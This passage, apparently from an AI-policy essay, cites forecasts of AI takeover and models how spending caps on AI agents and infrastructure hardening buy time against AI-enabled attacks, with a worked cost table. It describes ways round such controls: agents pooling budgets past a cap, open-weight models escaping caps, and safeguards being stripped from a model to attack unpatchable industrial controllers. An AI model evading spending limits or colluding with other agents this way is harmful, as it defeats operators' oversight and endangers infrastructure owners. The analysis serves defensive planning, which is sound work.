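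Other forecasts differ widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people remain sceptical of such short timelines.

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, new trading rules, DNA screening and rewrites of well-funded software could still be ready in time. The US government would finish replacing its encryption three to eight years too late, and most of the grid equipment in use then is already installed. Even if the forecast is five years too early, a transmission line proposed now would probably not be finished in time. AI can speed up design and programming, but limited factory capacity would still delay new transformers.

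The slower sectors therefore need measures that don't depend on new equipment. Grid operators can prepare to split a grid using existing lines and switches, regulators can lower a voltage limit, and hospitals can isolate their old scanners.

### How caps and hardening work together

A cap prevents a harm only if the budget B is below c, the least amount an agent must spend to cause it. Hardening raises c. Suppose a break-in costs at least $170, close to the median in the Zero Energy test. A cap of $500 is then too loose to prevent it. If hardening raises c to $2,000, the same cap prevents the break-in and the agent can still spend as much on its work as before. (The cap has to be below the cheapest successful attack, which in the actual test cost far less than the median.)

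As AI improves, c falls again. If it starts at c₀ and halves every h months, the cap works for

h × log₂(c₀/B)

months. Hardening that makes the harm k times as expensive adds h × log₂ k months, provided defenders finish it. Cutting the budget in half adds h months.

For example, suppose c starts at $8,000 and halves every six months, the cap is $500, and defenders need 18 months for a repair that makes the attack 16 times as expensive.

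| Month | Least cost without the repair | Least cost with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 12 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 18 | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| 24 | $500 | $8,000 |
| 36 | $125 | $2,000 |
| 48 | $31 | $500 |

Without a cap, an agent with $8,000 could cause the harm on the first day. With the cap alone, the protection ends in month 24. With both the cap and the repair, it lasts until month 48, because the cap holds long enough for the defenders to finish the repair. If the repair took 30 months, $500 would be enough to cause the harm for six months before it was finished. The operator could close that gap by cutting the budget to $250, if the agent can still do its job on that.

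Agents that pool their budgets weaken this protection. Sixteen agents with $500 each have $8,000 between them, which is enough from the first day until the repair is finished. The operator therefore has to cap their combined spending.

The cap also delays only the agents it covers. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears in month 12, anyone with $2,000 can use it for the attack six months before the defenders are ready. The adaptation buffer then determines the defenders' deadline, however low the cap is.

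Sometimes neither a cap nor hardening helps. Suppose somebody downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it at home, using $30 of electricity. The model finds a flaw in an industrial controller whose maker went out of business years ago. Owners run 50,000 of these controllers over the internet and cannot disconnect them without stopping production. If each failure costs $1,000, the attacker can cause $50 million of damage for $30. No company meters the attacker's computer, so there is no B. Nobody can supply an update, so c stays at $30 or falls. Until the owners can replace the controllers, the best they can do is keep spare parts and staff who can run the machines by hand, so each failure costs less.
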